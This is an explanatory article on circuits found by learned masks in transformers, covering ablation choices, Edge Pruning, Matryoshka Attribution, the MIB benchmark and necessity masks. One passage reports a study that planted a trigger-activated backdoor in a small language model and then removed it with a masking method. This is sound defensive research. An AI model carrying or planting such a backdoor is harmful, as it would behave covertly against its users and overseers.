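# Necessity and sufficiency in circuits found by learned masks

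## What is a learned mask, and what do sufficiency and necessity mean for one?

A learned mask is a set of trainable switches over the parts of a neural network whose own weights stay frozen. Each switch has a value between 0 and 1 that training adjusts. At the end, each value is rounded so that the part is either kept or removed. These masks come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it. A circuit is a subset of parts that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour, and training a mask is one way to search for it.

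A sufficiency mask is trained to preserve the behaviour while keeping as few parts of the network as possible, and a necessity mask is trained to destroy the behaviour while removing as few as possible. The two masks often select different parts as important. Much of this difference comes from how removal is defined and what the rest of the network does when a part is removed.

### The network as a graph

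Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Attention heads and MLP blocks read from this stream and add their output back to it. Attention heads move information between positions, while MLP blocks are small feed-forward networks that work on each position separately. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much circuit research began, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

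Since every block adds to the stream, the input to any block is a sum of everything that earlier blocks wrote. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of block $i$ as

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{1 \le j<i} y_j\Big)$$

where $y_0$ is the embedded prompt. Each term in the sum is a connection from one block to a later one. That makes the transformer a directed acyclic graph: heads and MLP blocks are the nodes, an edge runs from $j$ to $i$ wherever $i$ reads what $j$ wrote, and nothing loops back. A component is any part of this graph that a mask can switch off, whether a head, an MLP block, a single neuron or an edge. Edges give the finest control over routes, because removing a head silences it for all later readers while removing one edge silences it for a single reader. They are also far more numerous. Bhaskar and colleagues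 count 3.88 million in CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for code.

A behaviour here means a score on a dataset. The standard example is indirect object identification, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". It computes a logit, a raw score that it later converts into a probability, for every possible next token. The usual measure of the behaviour is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small averages a logit difference of 3.56 and ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

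*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives several reasons to measure the logit difference rather than accuracy. The residual stream is a sum, so each component's contribution to the logit difference is roughly additive. The logit difference also captures partial effects that are too small to change the top answer. A component that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally leaves the difference unchanged, so components that predict names in general don't obscure those that choose between names. However, the logit difference can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, so a change that damages the model indiscriminately may look like an improvement.

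### Corrupted prompts and replacement values

A transformer component's output has no "off" value, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, so removing a component requires replacing its output with another value. This substitution is called ablation, and the new value is called the replacement value.

Replacement values often come from a second prompt. The original sentence is the clean prompt, and the second is the corrupted prompt, which changes the information the task depends on and as little else as possible. In the example, changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. Wang and colleagues instead used sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, so that no name is the obvious continuation.

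The pair of prompts determines what an experiment can detect. If a component detects that the sentence calls for a name and behaves identically on both prompts, swapping its clean output for its corrupted output changes nothing. A mask can therefore remove it without affecting the result, even though the model could not do the task without it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts that ask which country a person leads, one about Angela Merkel and the other about Joe Biden. Comparing them finds components that track the person but misses those that detect that the answer should be a country. A circuit found this way explains the difference between two prompts. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which used corrupted-prompt values throughout, similarly cautions that its edge counts are not a claim that the circuit works with all other activity set to zero.

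Four replacement values matter for learned masks.

- Zero is the simplest. Wang and colleagues found it noisy and called it arbitrary, since later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a fixed offset. *Circuit Breaking* (2023), an early attempt to learn masks that remove a behaviour, adds that a zero can be so unusual at some points in the network that it conveys a strong signal of its own.
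- The mean is the component's average output over some reference set of prompts. It wipes out whatever varies across the set and leaves whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over their three-name sentences, separately for each sentence template, so that the grammatical role of each position survived.
- The corrupted-prompt value is what the component outputs on the partner of the clean prompt. The network really does produce such values, which is its main attraction. But the value still depends on the particular prompt, and Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, warn that it may therefore leak useful information about that prompt.
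- The fitted constant is Li and Janson's own proposal. It is the single value, the same for all prompts, that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to those of the intact model.

Replacing a component's output can do harm in two ways, according to Li and Janson. It deletes information that later components needed, and it can insert false information, making the model treat the prompt as a different prompt or as something unlike anything in training. Only the first kind of harm measures what the component contributed. The fitted constant is chosen to do the least damage, which keeps the second kind small, though it may not remove it. No formula gives this constant directly, so it has to be trained. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and runs up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent. The choice among the four kinds of replacement can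 change the resulting circuit.

### The gate, and why it is continuous only for a while

A mask needs a way to slide between keeping a component and ablating it. In Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, each edge from $j$ to $i$ has a mask value $z_{ji}$, and block $i$ receives

$$\sum_{j<i}\big(z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big)$$

where $y_j$ is the clean value and $\tilde y_j$ the replacement value, in their case the one from the corrupted prompt. At $z=1$ the edge carries its ordinary signal, at $z=0$ it carries only the replacement, and in between it carries a blend. A mask over whole heads uses the same expression with one $z_j$ for all readers of head $j$. With zero as the replacement value the second term vanishes and the gate just scales the output, which is how *Causal Head Gating* (2025) applies it to attention heads.

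The "clean value" is what a component computes from the inputs that reach it in the masked network, not a recording from an undisturbed run. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit for its version of the gate, in which only the replacement value comes from an undisturbed run, on the other prompt. A component that the mask keeps may therefore receive damaged inputs from components that the mask removed, and may output something it would never output in the intact model. It can also compensate for a removed component.

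Letting $z$ take fractional values allows gradient descent to replace a search over every subset of components. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small alone have $2^{144}$ subsets, about $2\times10^{43}$, which is too many to test one by one. Gradient descent instead uses the slope of the score for each switch, which is how much the score changes when the switch changes slightly. A switch that can only be 0 or 1 has no slope. With fractional values, one forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the slopes for all the switches at once.

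Rounding the trained mask determines which components are in the circuit. A head at $z=0.4$ is neither in the circuit nor out of it, and it passes on a blend that neither prompt produces. Bhaskar and colleagues round at a threshold such as 0.5. However, the rounded mask is a different intervention from the fractional one, and a network that did well on blends may do worse when every mask value is zero or one. Scores from the end of training are therefore weak evidence about the circuit. Arora and colleagues train with fractional masks but take the measurement that matters, which is performance with masks of zeros and ones.

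### Sufficient sets, cuts and essential components

Let $V$ be the set of all components that the mask covers. For any subset $K$ of $V$, let $F(K)$ be the average logit difference when the network keeps $K$ and ablates everything else in $V$. Then $F(V)$ is the score of the intact model and $F(\varnothing)$ the score with every covered component ablated. Choose a threshold $\tau$ between these two, and count the behaviour as preserved when the score is at least $\tau$ and destroyed when it is lower. Three definitions follow:

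- $S$ is a sufficient set if $F(S) \ge \tau$.
- $K$ is a cut if $F(V \setminus K) < \tau$.
- $i$ is an essential component if $F(V \setminus \{i\}) < \tau$.

So an essential component is a cut with one member. Researchers often set two thresholds, a high one for "preserved" and a low one for "destroyed", and treat results between them as partial damage.

All three definitions depend on $V$. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads for the Mary-and-John task, but they ablated only heads and left every MLP block running. The model could no longer do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first layer were removed. The heads are therefore close to sufficient only when the MLP blocks are intact.

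A cut shows that the behaviour cannot survive the loss of all its members together, but not that the behaviour needs each one. Adding a component unrelated to the task to a cut will normally produce another cut. *Circuit Condensation* tested circuits in models that had additional training meant to concentrate a behaviour in few edges. Removing all of a circuit's edges lowered median accuracy on indirect object identification to 0.52, compared with 0.98 for removing an equal number of random edges. Yet only 15% of the circuit's edges mattered when removed alone, and in comparison circuits from models without that training the median share was zero. The other 85% might be able to substitute for one another, or they might be irrelevant to the task, and these percentages cannot distinguish the two cases. Restoring one member while the rest of the cut stays out could help distinguish them. If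 the behaviour returns, that member contributes to it, at least when the others are absent.

The padding example assumes that adding components to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a criterion with this property monotonic. If the criterion is monotonic, every superset of a cut is a cut, and every sufficient set shares at least one member with every cut. (If a sufficient set $S$ avoided a cut $K$, then $S$ would lie inside $V \setminus K$, so $V \setminus K$ would also be sufficient and $K$ would not be a cut.) Hadad and colleagues work with "blocking sets", whose removal makes every possible circuit insufficient. For monotonic criteria, these are the same as cuts.

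Monotonicity can fail, meaning that adding a component to a sufficient circuit can make it insufficient. Hadad and colleagues build a toy network from six parts whose outputs combine by exclusive-or, and whose correct answer is the second of two input bits. The first part outputs that bit, so it is sufficient alone. Adding the second part, which outputs the other bit, makes the answer wrong half the time. Adding the third, a duplicate of the second, cancels the error. Removing any one part from this three-part circuit makes it fail, even though the first part alone is sufficient. A circuit can therefore need a component that the network does not, and a component is essential only if the network needs it. A milder case occurs in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found two heads that consistently push against the right name, so adding either one to a sufficient set lowers the set's score.

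Graded versions of these definitions avoid the threshold. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, report two numbers for a circuit $S$, which in the notation above are

$$\text{faithfulness}(S)=\frac{F(S)-F(\varnothing)}{F(V)-F(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{kill}(S)=\frac{F(V)-F(V\setminus S)}{F(V)-F(\varnothing)}.$$

Algebraically, $\text{kill}(S) = 1 - \text{faithfulness}(V\setminus S)$, so a circuit is necessary to exactly the degree that the rest of the network is insufficient. Faithfulness depends on how the circuit performs alone, while kill depends on how the rest of the network performs without it. A high value for one places no general limit on the other, especially when the network has redundant pathways.

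### Noising and denoising

Much of the literature describes these experiments in another vocabulary, and it invites a mistake. Activation patching means running the network on one prompt while overwriting some activations with values saved from a run on another. Noising writes corrupted values into a clean run. Denoising writes clean values into a corrupted run. For a clean prompt $x$, a corrupted prompt $x'$ and a set of components $M$, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the two effects as

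$$\text{noising: } Y(x, M(x)) - Y(x, M(x')), \qquad \text{denoising: } Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x', M(x'))$$

where $Y(x, M(x'))$ is the model's score on $x$ with $M$ set to the values it takes on $x'$. The first measures how much of the behaviour goes when $M$ alone changes, the second how much comes back when $M$ alone returns.

For a single component, noising tests necessity and denoising tests sufficiency. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. If a result requires both $A$ and $B$, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not recover it because the other is still corrupted. If either $A$ or $B$ is enough, restoring one recovers the result, but corrupting only one does not break it.

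Whether noising tests necessity or sufficiency depends on which set receives the noise. Corrupting everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient, so the rule "noising tests necessity" can't be applied to whole circuits without checking what is being noised. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists the direction of an ablation and the set it applies to as two of six separate choices that specify a method. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how language models represent animacy, keeps only the top-ranked edges to test sufficiency, then ablates those same edges from the full model to test necessity.

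| Run starts from | Intervention | Outcome that counts in favour | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | Corrupt the circuit | Behaviour disappears | Necessity of the circuit as a set |
| Clean prompt | Corrupt everything outside the circuit | Behaviour survives | Sufficiency of the circuit in isolation |
| Corrupted prompt | Restore the circuit's clean activations | Behaviour returns | Sufficiency to restore |

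The last two rows are both called sufficiency, but they can give different answers. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron reads both words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's clean activation in a corrupted run brings "Prize" back, because that activation already contains the head's contribution. If the neuron is instead isolated, with everything else corrupted, it has to recompute its output from the wrong words, so it fails. In their terms, restoration finds a cross-section of the circuit, while isolation requires all of it.

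Restoration is also lenient about components downstream of the restored ones, which run freely and can carry the signal to the output without counting as members of the circuit.

Learned masks are usually tested by noising, because the gate formula starts from the clean prompt and switches in replacement values. When those values come from a corrupted prompt, the sufficiency mask corrupts everything outside the set it selects, and the necessity mask corrupts the set itself. Some methods can work differently. For example, JuntaLearner, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduce to learn which sets of components to patch, can train on the denoising effect instead. A set is then sufficient if patching it restores the behavior.

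## How is a mask trained to keep a behaviour while removing the rest?

To train a sufficiency mask, researchers ablate everything outside the kept set and use gradient descent to shrink that set for as long as the network still gives its usual output. Write $p(\cdot\mid x)$ for the full model's probabilities for the next token and $p_z(\cdot\mid x,x')$ for the probabilities under a mask $z$, where $x$ is the clean prompt and $x'$ the corrupted one. The objective is

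$$\min_z\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\Big[D\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_z(\cdot\mid x,x')\big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

$D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_z(y)}$, which is zero when the two sets are identical. The second term counts the kept components once every $z_i$ is 0 or 1, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for keeping each one.

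This objective doesn't use the correct answer. If the full model picks the wrong name in a sentence, a mask with low divergence has to reproduce the mistake. Some methods replace the divergence with a task score, such as the logit difference, and can find quite different circuits.

If no single change can improve a finished mask, dropping any component it keeps would raise the divergence by at least the penalty $\lambda$. This compares two heavily ablated networks, one with the component and one without it. The objective never measures the effect of removing the component from the full model, so a low loss is no evidence that the full model needs it.

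### Edge Pruning

In Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues fix the share of edges to remove and minimise the divergence at that share, instead of charging a fixed price per edge. One training step works like this:

1. Run the full model on the corrupted prompt and store what every block outputs.
2. Draw a gate value between 0 and 1 for every edge.
3. Run the clean prompt, giving each block its own blend of clean and corrupted inputs according to the gates on its incoming edges.
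4. Compare the output with the full model's, add a term for missing the sparsity target, and adjust the gates.

Step 3 requires a change to the transformer. Normally every block reads the same running sum, but here each reader needs a different one. The modified model therefore stores all earlier outputs and adds them up separately for each reader, which takes a lot of memory.

The gates in step 2 are random because the number of open gates has no slope, whereas the probability that a gate is open changes smoothly. For each edge the method learns one number, $\log\alpha$, and draws the gate from it:

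$$u \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1), \qquad s = \sigma\Big(\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha\Big), \qquad z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The last formula stretches that range to between −0.1 and 1.1 and then clips it, so a gate can be exactly 0 or exactly 1. At $\log\alpha = 0$, a gate is exactly 0 in about 3% of draws and exactly 1 in about another 3%. At $\log\alpha=-3$, it is exactly 0 in about 71% of draws. This distribution, called hard-concrete, comes from earlier work on shrinking networks. Because it allows edges to be fully removed during training, the final rounding should disrupt the model less.

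The sparsity term is $\lambda_1(t-\rho)+\lambda_2(t-\rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the current share of removed edges and $t$ is the target share. Gradient ascent adjusts both multipliers, so the pressure to remove edges grows while $\rho$ is below $t$. The target starts at zero and rises over training. The share of removed edges usually settles slightly below the target, and Bhaskar and colleagues recommend a final target above 1. No mask can reach that target, but it keeps pushing training towards sparser circuits.

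High sparsity was hard to reach with edge gates alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a gate for each node and multiplied it into the gates of all the node's outgoing edges. This lets training discard many edges at once. After training, rounding the gates gives the final list of kept edges.

In 2024 the main alternatives to Edge Pruning were ACDC, which tries removing edges one at a time and drops those that matter little, and edge attribution patching, which estimates every edge's effect from gradients. On GPT-2 small, the three methods gave similar results for the Mary-and-John task with a single sentence template and for a task of choosing "he" or "she". Edge Pruning was clearly closer to the full model on harder tasks, including a Mary-and-John dataset with 30 templates. On that dataset, it matched ACDC's faithfulness with about 2.65 times fewer edges, removing 98.8% of the model's edges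 compared with ACDC's 96.8%. The table compares all three methods on the 30-template task with about 96.6% of edges removed.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | too slow to run | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, so both alternatives did worse than chance at this sparsity. Edge Pruning trains all the edges together on the same divergence that the table reports, which probably explains much of its advantage.

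A low divergence doesn't show that these are the edges GPT-2 uses, and nobody knows GPT-2's true circuit to check against. The true circuit is known for models made with Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights. Bhaskar and colleagues compiled one program that tracks what fraction of a sequence so far is the letter x and another that reverses a list. With zero as the replacement value, Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly. That is encouraging, but both programs are tiny, and a trained model, unlike a compiled one, may have several routes to an answer.

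The largest test was on CodeLlama-13B, which had to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False". Bhaskar and colleagues trained one mask on prompts with written instructions and another on prompts with three worked examples, using 32 H100 GPUs. The instruction circuit kept 1,041 edges, about 0.03% of the total, and scored 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. The worked-example circuit kept 1,464 edges and scored 87.25%, compared with 89.25%. Despite the similar accuracy, each circuit disagreed with the full model about 10% of the time.

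Sparsity and faithfulness were very consistent across random starting values, but this doesn't guarantee that each run finds the same edges. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the full model computes them.

### Matryoshka Attribution

Edge Pruning needs a separate training run for each circuit size. Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, trains for all sizes at once and returns a ranking of components.

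Each component has a score $s_i$, which starts at zero. At every training step the method draws a random budget $k$ between 1 and one less than the number of components, and sets the mask to

$$z_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i z_i = k$$

The shift $c_k$ is the same for every component, and a simple numerical search finds it. Suppose four components have scores 3, 1, 0 and −2. For a budget of 2, the shift is −0.5 and the mask values are 0.92, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.08. For a budget of 1, the shift is about −2.27 and the mask values fall to 0.67, 0.22, 0.09 and 0.01. The model then runs with this mask, and gradient descent adjusts the scores to improve the result. The method needs no sparsity penalty, because the budget limits how much the mask can keep.

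Adding the same amount to every score never changes their order, so the top 10 components are always among the top 20, and one training run gives a circuit of every size. The two older mask methods that Arora and colleagues tested needed a separate mask for each size, and a sweep over sizes took about 50 times as much compute.

Nesting also restricts which circuits can be found. If component A is the best single component to keep, but B and C together are the best pair, no ranking can produce both circuits. The loss may be small in practice, since Arora and colleagues found that the older methods produced nearly nested sets even though they could have produced unrelated ones at each size.

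### What the benchmark measures

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of April 2025, scores circuits on four tasks: Mary-and-John sentences, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, though not every model for every task. Researchers submit circuits, and the organisers test them on private data.

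The benchmark evaluates a method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. At each size it keeps the circuit $C_k$, gives everything else its value from the corrupted prompt, and computes faithfulness as defined above (0 for the fully ablated model, 1 for the intact one). The integrated circuit performance ratio, or CPR, is the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 \text{faithfulness}(C_k)\,dk \;\approx\; \sum_{i} (k_{i+1}-k_i)\,\frac{\text{faithfulness}(C_{k_i})+\text{faithfulness}(C_{k_{i+1}})}{2}$$

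where $k$ is the share of edges in the circuit. Edge-level Matryoshka Attribution led the public leaderboard when Arora and colleagues wrote, with an average CPR of 5.6 on the private test data. The runner-up had 1.95. The lead held for every pairing of model and task, by margins of 46% to 343%.

A method whose circuits matched the full model exactly at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. This can happen because Arora and colleagues trained the mask to maximise the logit difference, which rewards leaving out components that favour the wrong answer, like the two heads Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2.

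The benchmark's second metric, the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), is for researchers who want the circuit to behave as the model does. It is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so faithfulness above 1 counts against a method. Uniform Gradient Sampling, an earlier mask method from Li and Janson, was competitive with the best methods on CMD where it could run, but less so on CPR. *MIB* attributes this to the method's objective of maintaining the model's behaviour.

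Small circuits also have little effect on CPR. Sizes up to 1% of the edges take up less than a hundredth of the curve's width, while sizes above 50% take up half. A random ranking scores about 0.25 only because faithfulness climbs from roughly 0 to 1 over that last half. Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure called compactness, which uses accuracy instead of the logit difference and spaces the sizes logarithmically. On this measure, Matryoshka Attribution beat integrated gradients, which needs no trained mask, for some kinds of component and came close behind it for others. Drawing small budgets more often during training put Matryoshka Attribution ahead but lowered its CPR somewhat.

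CPR does not test what happens when the circuit is removed, because every point on its curve comes from a run that keeps the circuit and removes the rest. If a network has two interchangeable routes to the answer, a ranking that puts one of them first can score as well as it would if that route were the only one. Telling the two cases apart requires a test of necessity, such as the kill score from the previous section.

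### Masks from a controller network

The masks described so far are fixed after training, so the same components are on for every prompt. A controller network instead takes each input and outputs a mask for it.

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, introduced an early version called DiffMask. Its switches act on the words of the input, or on the hidden states (the model's internal vectors for those words at a given layer), rather than on heads or edges. The model first reads the whole text. A small controller then takes the hidden states up to some layer and marks each word to keep or drop. A learned constant vector replaces the dropped words, and the model runs again. Training solves

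$$\min \sum_x \big(\text{number of words kept for } x\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\hat x)\big) \le m \ \text{ for every } x$$

where $\hat x$ is the masked input, $f$ gives the model's output probabilities and $m$ is a fixed tolerance. Edge Pruning fixes the size of the circuit and minimises the divergence, while DiffMask limits the divergence and minimises the size. What it preserves is the model's full output on each input.

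Searching for the smallest sufficient set separately for each input can give a misleading explanation. De Cao and colleagues show this with a small network that judges whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. When the answer is yes, a single 8 is sufficient, because a list containing only that 8 gets the same answer. But the network is right more than 99% of the time, so it must be counting both 8s and 1s rather than relying on one digit. De Cao and colleagues call this problem hindsight bias. Someone who knows the answer can drop part of the input without changing the result, but the model may still have used that part.

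The controller avoids this because it can use only the information in the hidden states and applies the same weights to every input. When it read only the first layer, where the hidden states did not yet combine the digits with the question, it kept the whole list. When it read the next layer, it kept exactly the 8s and 1s. At that layer, its divergence from the known correct attribution was 0.00, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for the other methods. On a question-answering model, De Cao and colleagues also trained a separate mask for each example without a controller, and these masks resembled the over-pruned results of direct search.

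A per-input sufficiency mask is less informative when there are fewer limits on how it is chosen. For example, a controller that reads the model's last layers could find the answer there and select any mask that reproduces it. De Cao and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier method whose mask network reads later layers.

Controllers later moved from words to weights. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of output. Training learns the pieces themselves while holding their sum close to the original weights, so this goes further than a mask over existing parts. A very small network for each piece estimates its causal importance $g$ on the current input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). The method then draws a mask value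 at random between $g$ and 1:

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad r \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1)$$

A piece with $g=1$ always stays, and one with $g=0$ may be anywhere from fully removed to fully present. The loss penalises large importances and any change in the model's output. The mask is therefore trained to preserve the output however much of each unimportant piece is removed, which is a stricter requirement than for an ordinary sufficiency mask. The 2025 experiments covered only toy models with known mechanisms.

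Its successor, VPD, comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026). VPD also trains on masks optimised by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible within the allowed range. The aim is for every set of pieces that includes the important ones to be sufficient, which would rule out the failures of monotonicity from the previous section. An ordinary sufficiency mask can drop two pieces that cancel each other, but VPD has to count both as important because removing only one does damage.

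The important set $S$ must therefore contain every essential piece. Suppose removing piece $i$ alone breaks the output, and $S$ leaves $i$ out. Then the full model without $i$ still contains all of $S$, so it should be sufficient, which is a contradiction. But a piece in $S$ isn't necessarily essential, because when two routes are interchangeable, $S$ needs only one of them, and the full model can use the other if that one is removed.

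This argument applies only as far as training achieves its aim. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found 9,972 pieces in use, of which 205 on average mattered at any one token position. The model's prediction loss was 2.71 intact and 2.84 under random masks. It rose to 3.02 when they kept only the pieces with importance above 0.5, a loss the original model had reached after 8% of its training compute. Masks chosen to be harmful did more damage, and the divergence from the intact model grew from 0.83 after 20 steps of search to 25.3 after 160. So the claim about "every set" roughly holds for random sets but fails for sets found by a long search, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

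Decomposing a whole model this way takes a lot of compute. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey recover only the pieces that process chosen inputs, from a single prompt to a large subtask. One large component handles all other data.

### One input and a whole dataset

Learning a mask for one input is a different problem from learning one for a dataset, even with the same objective. A set is sufficient for a dataset if it preserves the behaviour on every input, and it is a cut for the dataset if removing it destroys the behaviour on every input. A sufficient set for the dataset must therefore contain a sufficient set for each input, and a cut for the dataset must contain a cut for each input. Both can be much larger than any single input requires.

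Suppose a model shows the behaviour on one input as long as component A or B is present, and on another as long as B or C is. B alone is sufficient for both inputs, but removing only B doesn't destroy the behaviour on either, because A is enough for the first and C for the second. The smallest cut is {A, B} for the first input and {B, C} for the second, so a cut for the whole dataset has to remove all three components.

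Combining per-input masks can also miss the best dataset-level answer. Suppose A or B is sufficient for the first input, and B or C for the second. Separate masks might pick A and C. If sufficiency is monotonic, their union is sufficient for both inputs, but it has twice as many components as B alone. Training a single mask on the whole dataset favours B, while training a controller to choose a mask for each input favours such overlap only if the loss includes a term for it. VPD's loss includes a penalty on how often each piece is important.

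Bhaskar and colleagues found two circuits in CodeLlama, one for instruction prompts and one for prompts with worked examples. The instruction circuit scored 74.5% on worked-example prompts (89.25% for the full model), and the worked-example circuit scored 75.75% on instruction prompts (82% for the full model). Each circuit was therefore only partly sufficient for the other kind of prompt. The 653 edges they shared did worse than either circuit, scoring 72.5% on instruction prompts and 68.25% on worked-example prompts. The union of the two circuits has 1,852 edges, and a single mask trained on both kinds of prompt might need fewer.

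Most training objectives average the loss over the dataset, so they don't require a mask to succeed on every input. If a mask gives a logit difference of 7 on half the sentences and −1 on the other half, the average is 3, close to GPT-2's normal 3.56, yet the model prefers the wrong name half the time. Such a mask may not contain a sufficient set of components for the sentences it gets wrong. Similarly, removing a set of components can bring the average down to zero while the model still prefers the right name in many sentences. Checking whether a dataset mask is sufficient for each input requires scores for individual inputs.

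## How is a mask trained to destroy a behaviour by removing little?

To train a necessity mask, researchers start from the intact network and use gradient descent to find a small set of components whose ablation destroys the behaviour but leaves the network's other abilities alone. Write $L_{\text{target}}(z)$ for the masked model's average loss on examples of the behaviour and $L_{\text{other}}(z)$ for its average loss on other data. The objective is

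$$\min_z\; L_{\text{other}}(z) - \alpha\,L_{\text{target}}(z) + \lambda\sum_i (1-z_i)$$

For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so a high loss means poor prediction. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the mask to raise the loss on the target behaviour, and $\alpha$ sets how much damage to other data is acceptable. The last term adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each removed component, whereas a sufficiency mask is penalised for each component it keeps.

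If no single change can improve a finished mask, restoring any one removed component while the others stay removed would make the first two terms worse by at least $\lambda$. Removing only that component may still have no effect. Unlike the same comparison for a sufficiency mask, this one takes place in an almost intact network, where most of the remaining components receive nearly normal inputs.

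### Why the mask must protect other data

Without $L_{\text{other}}$, the smallest ablation that raises the target loss is usually one that breaks something every prediction depends on, such as the edges into the output. By the definitions above, those edges are a cut for the behaviour, but also for everything else the model does. $L_{\text{other}}$ makes the mask specific, meaning that the ablation affects the target behaviour and leaves others intact. A sufficiency mask needs such a term less, because a broken network can't reproduce the behaviour.

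Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, compared two masks over individual weights, Subnet and BalancedSubnet. Only BalancedSubnet has a term protecting other data. They trained a small transformer on number sequences and planted a backdoor: after a trigger, some training sequences continued with one repeated token. The intact model reproduced 99.5% of the backdoored sequences and was 97.0% accurate on ordinary ones. Subnet cut reproduction of the backdoored sequences to 1.1%, but accuracy on ordinary ones fell to 61.6%. BalancedSubnet removed the backdoor completely and kept accuracy at 96.8%.

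In a small language model trained on Wikipedia, Subnet failed at both goals. The model still reproduced 96.8% of the backdoored sequences, and its perplexity on test text (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) rose from 63 to 110. BalancedSubnet again removed the backdoor, with a perplexity of 72.

Protecting other data doesn't block every shortcut. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau trained a small network with 50 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then looked for a mask that would stop it recognising a 3. With one output neuron per digit, a mask could remove every edge into the output for "3". This would not reduce accuracy on the other digits, so $L_{\text{other}}$ would not penalise it, but researchers would learn nothing about how the network recognises a 3. Li, Davies and Nadeau therefore merged the digits into five pairs, so that the output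 neuron for 3 also had to recognise a second digit.

A mask trained on 30 examples of the digit 3 removed 400 of about 38,000 edges. Accuracy on new 3s fell from near-perfect to 21%, close to the 20% expected from random guessing among five outputs. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99% to 97%.

### What counts as destroyed

The objective above rewards raising the target loss without limit. A model with no information about the next token would give all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability, for a loss of about 10.8. To go higher, it has to favour wrong tokens over the correct ones, which is a new behaviour rather than the absence of the old one. A large enough increase in target loss can also outweigh any amount of damage to performance on other data.

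Training a mask towards chance-level performance removes the reward for pushing performance below chance. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues, 2023) trained masks to make the model's prediction uniform over its whole vocabulary. This requires more than forgetting a fact. A model that had forgotten what a house is would still expect a noun or an adjective after "A house is a", but a uniform prediction gives "building" and "of" the same probability.

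Chance among the available answers is a narrower target. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) used this target. With four options, for example, they pushed the probability of the right answer towards 0.25 and the combined probability of the wrong answers towards 0.75. The aim was to make the model change its answer rather than stop answering.

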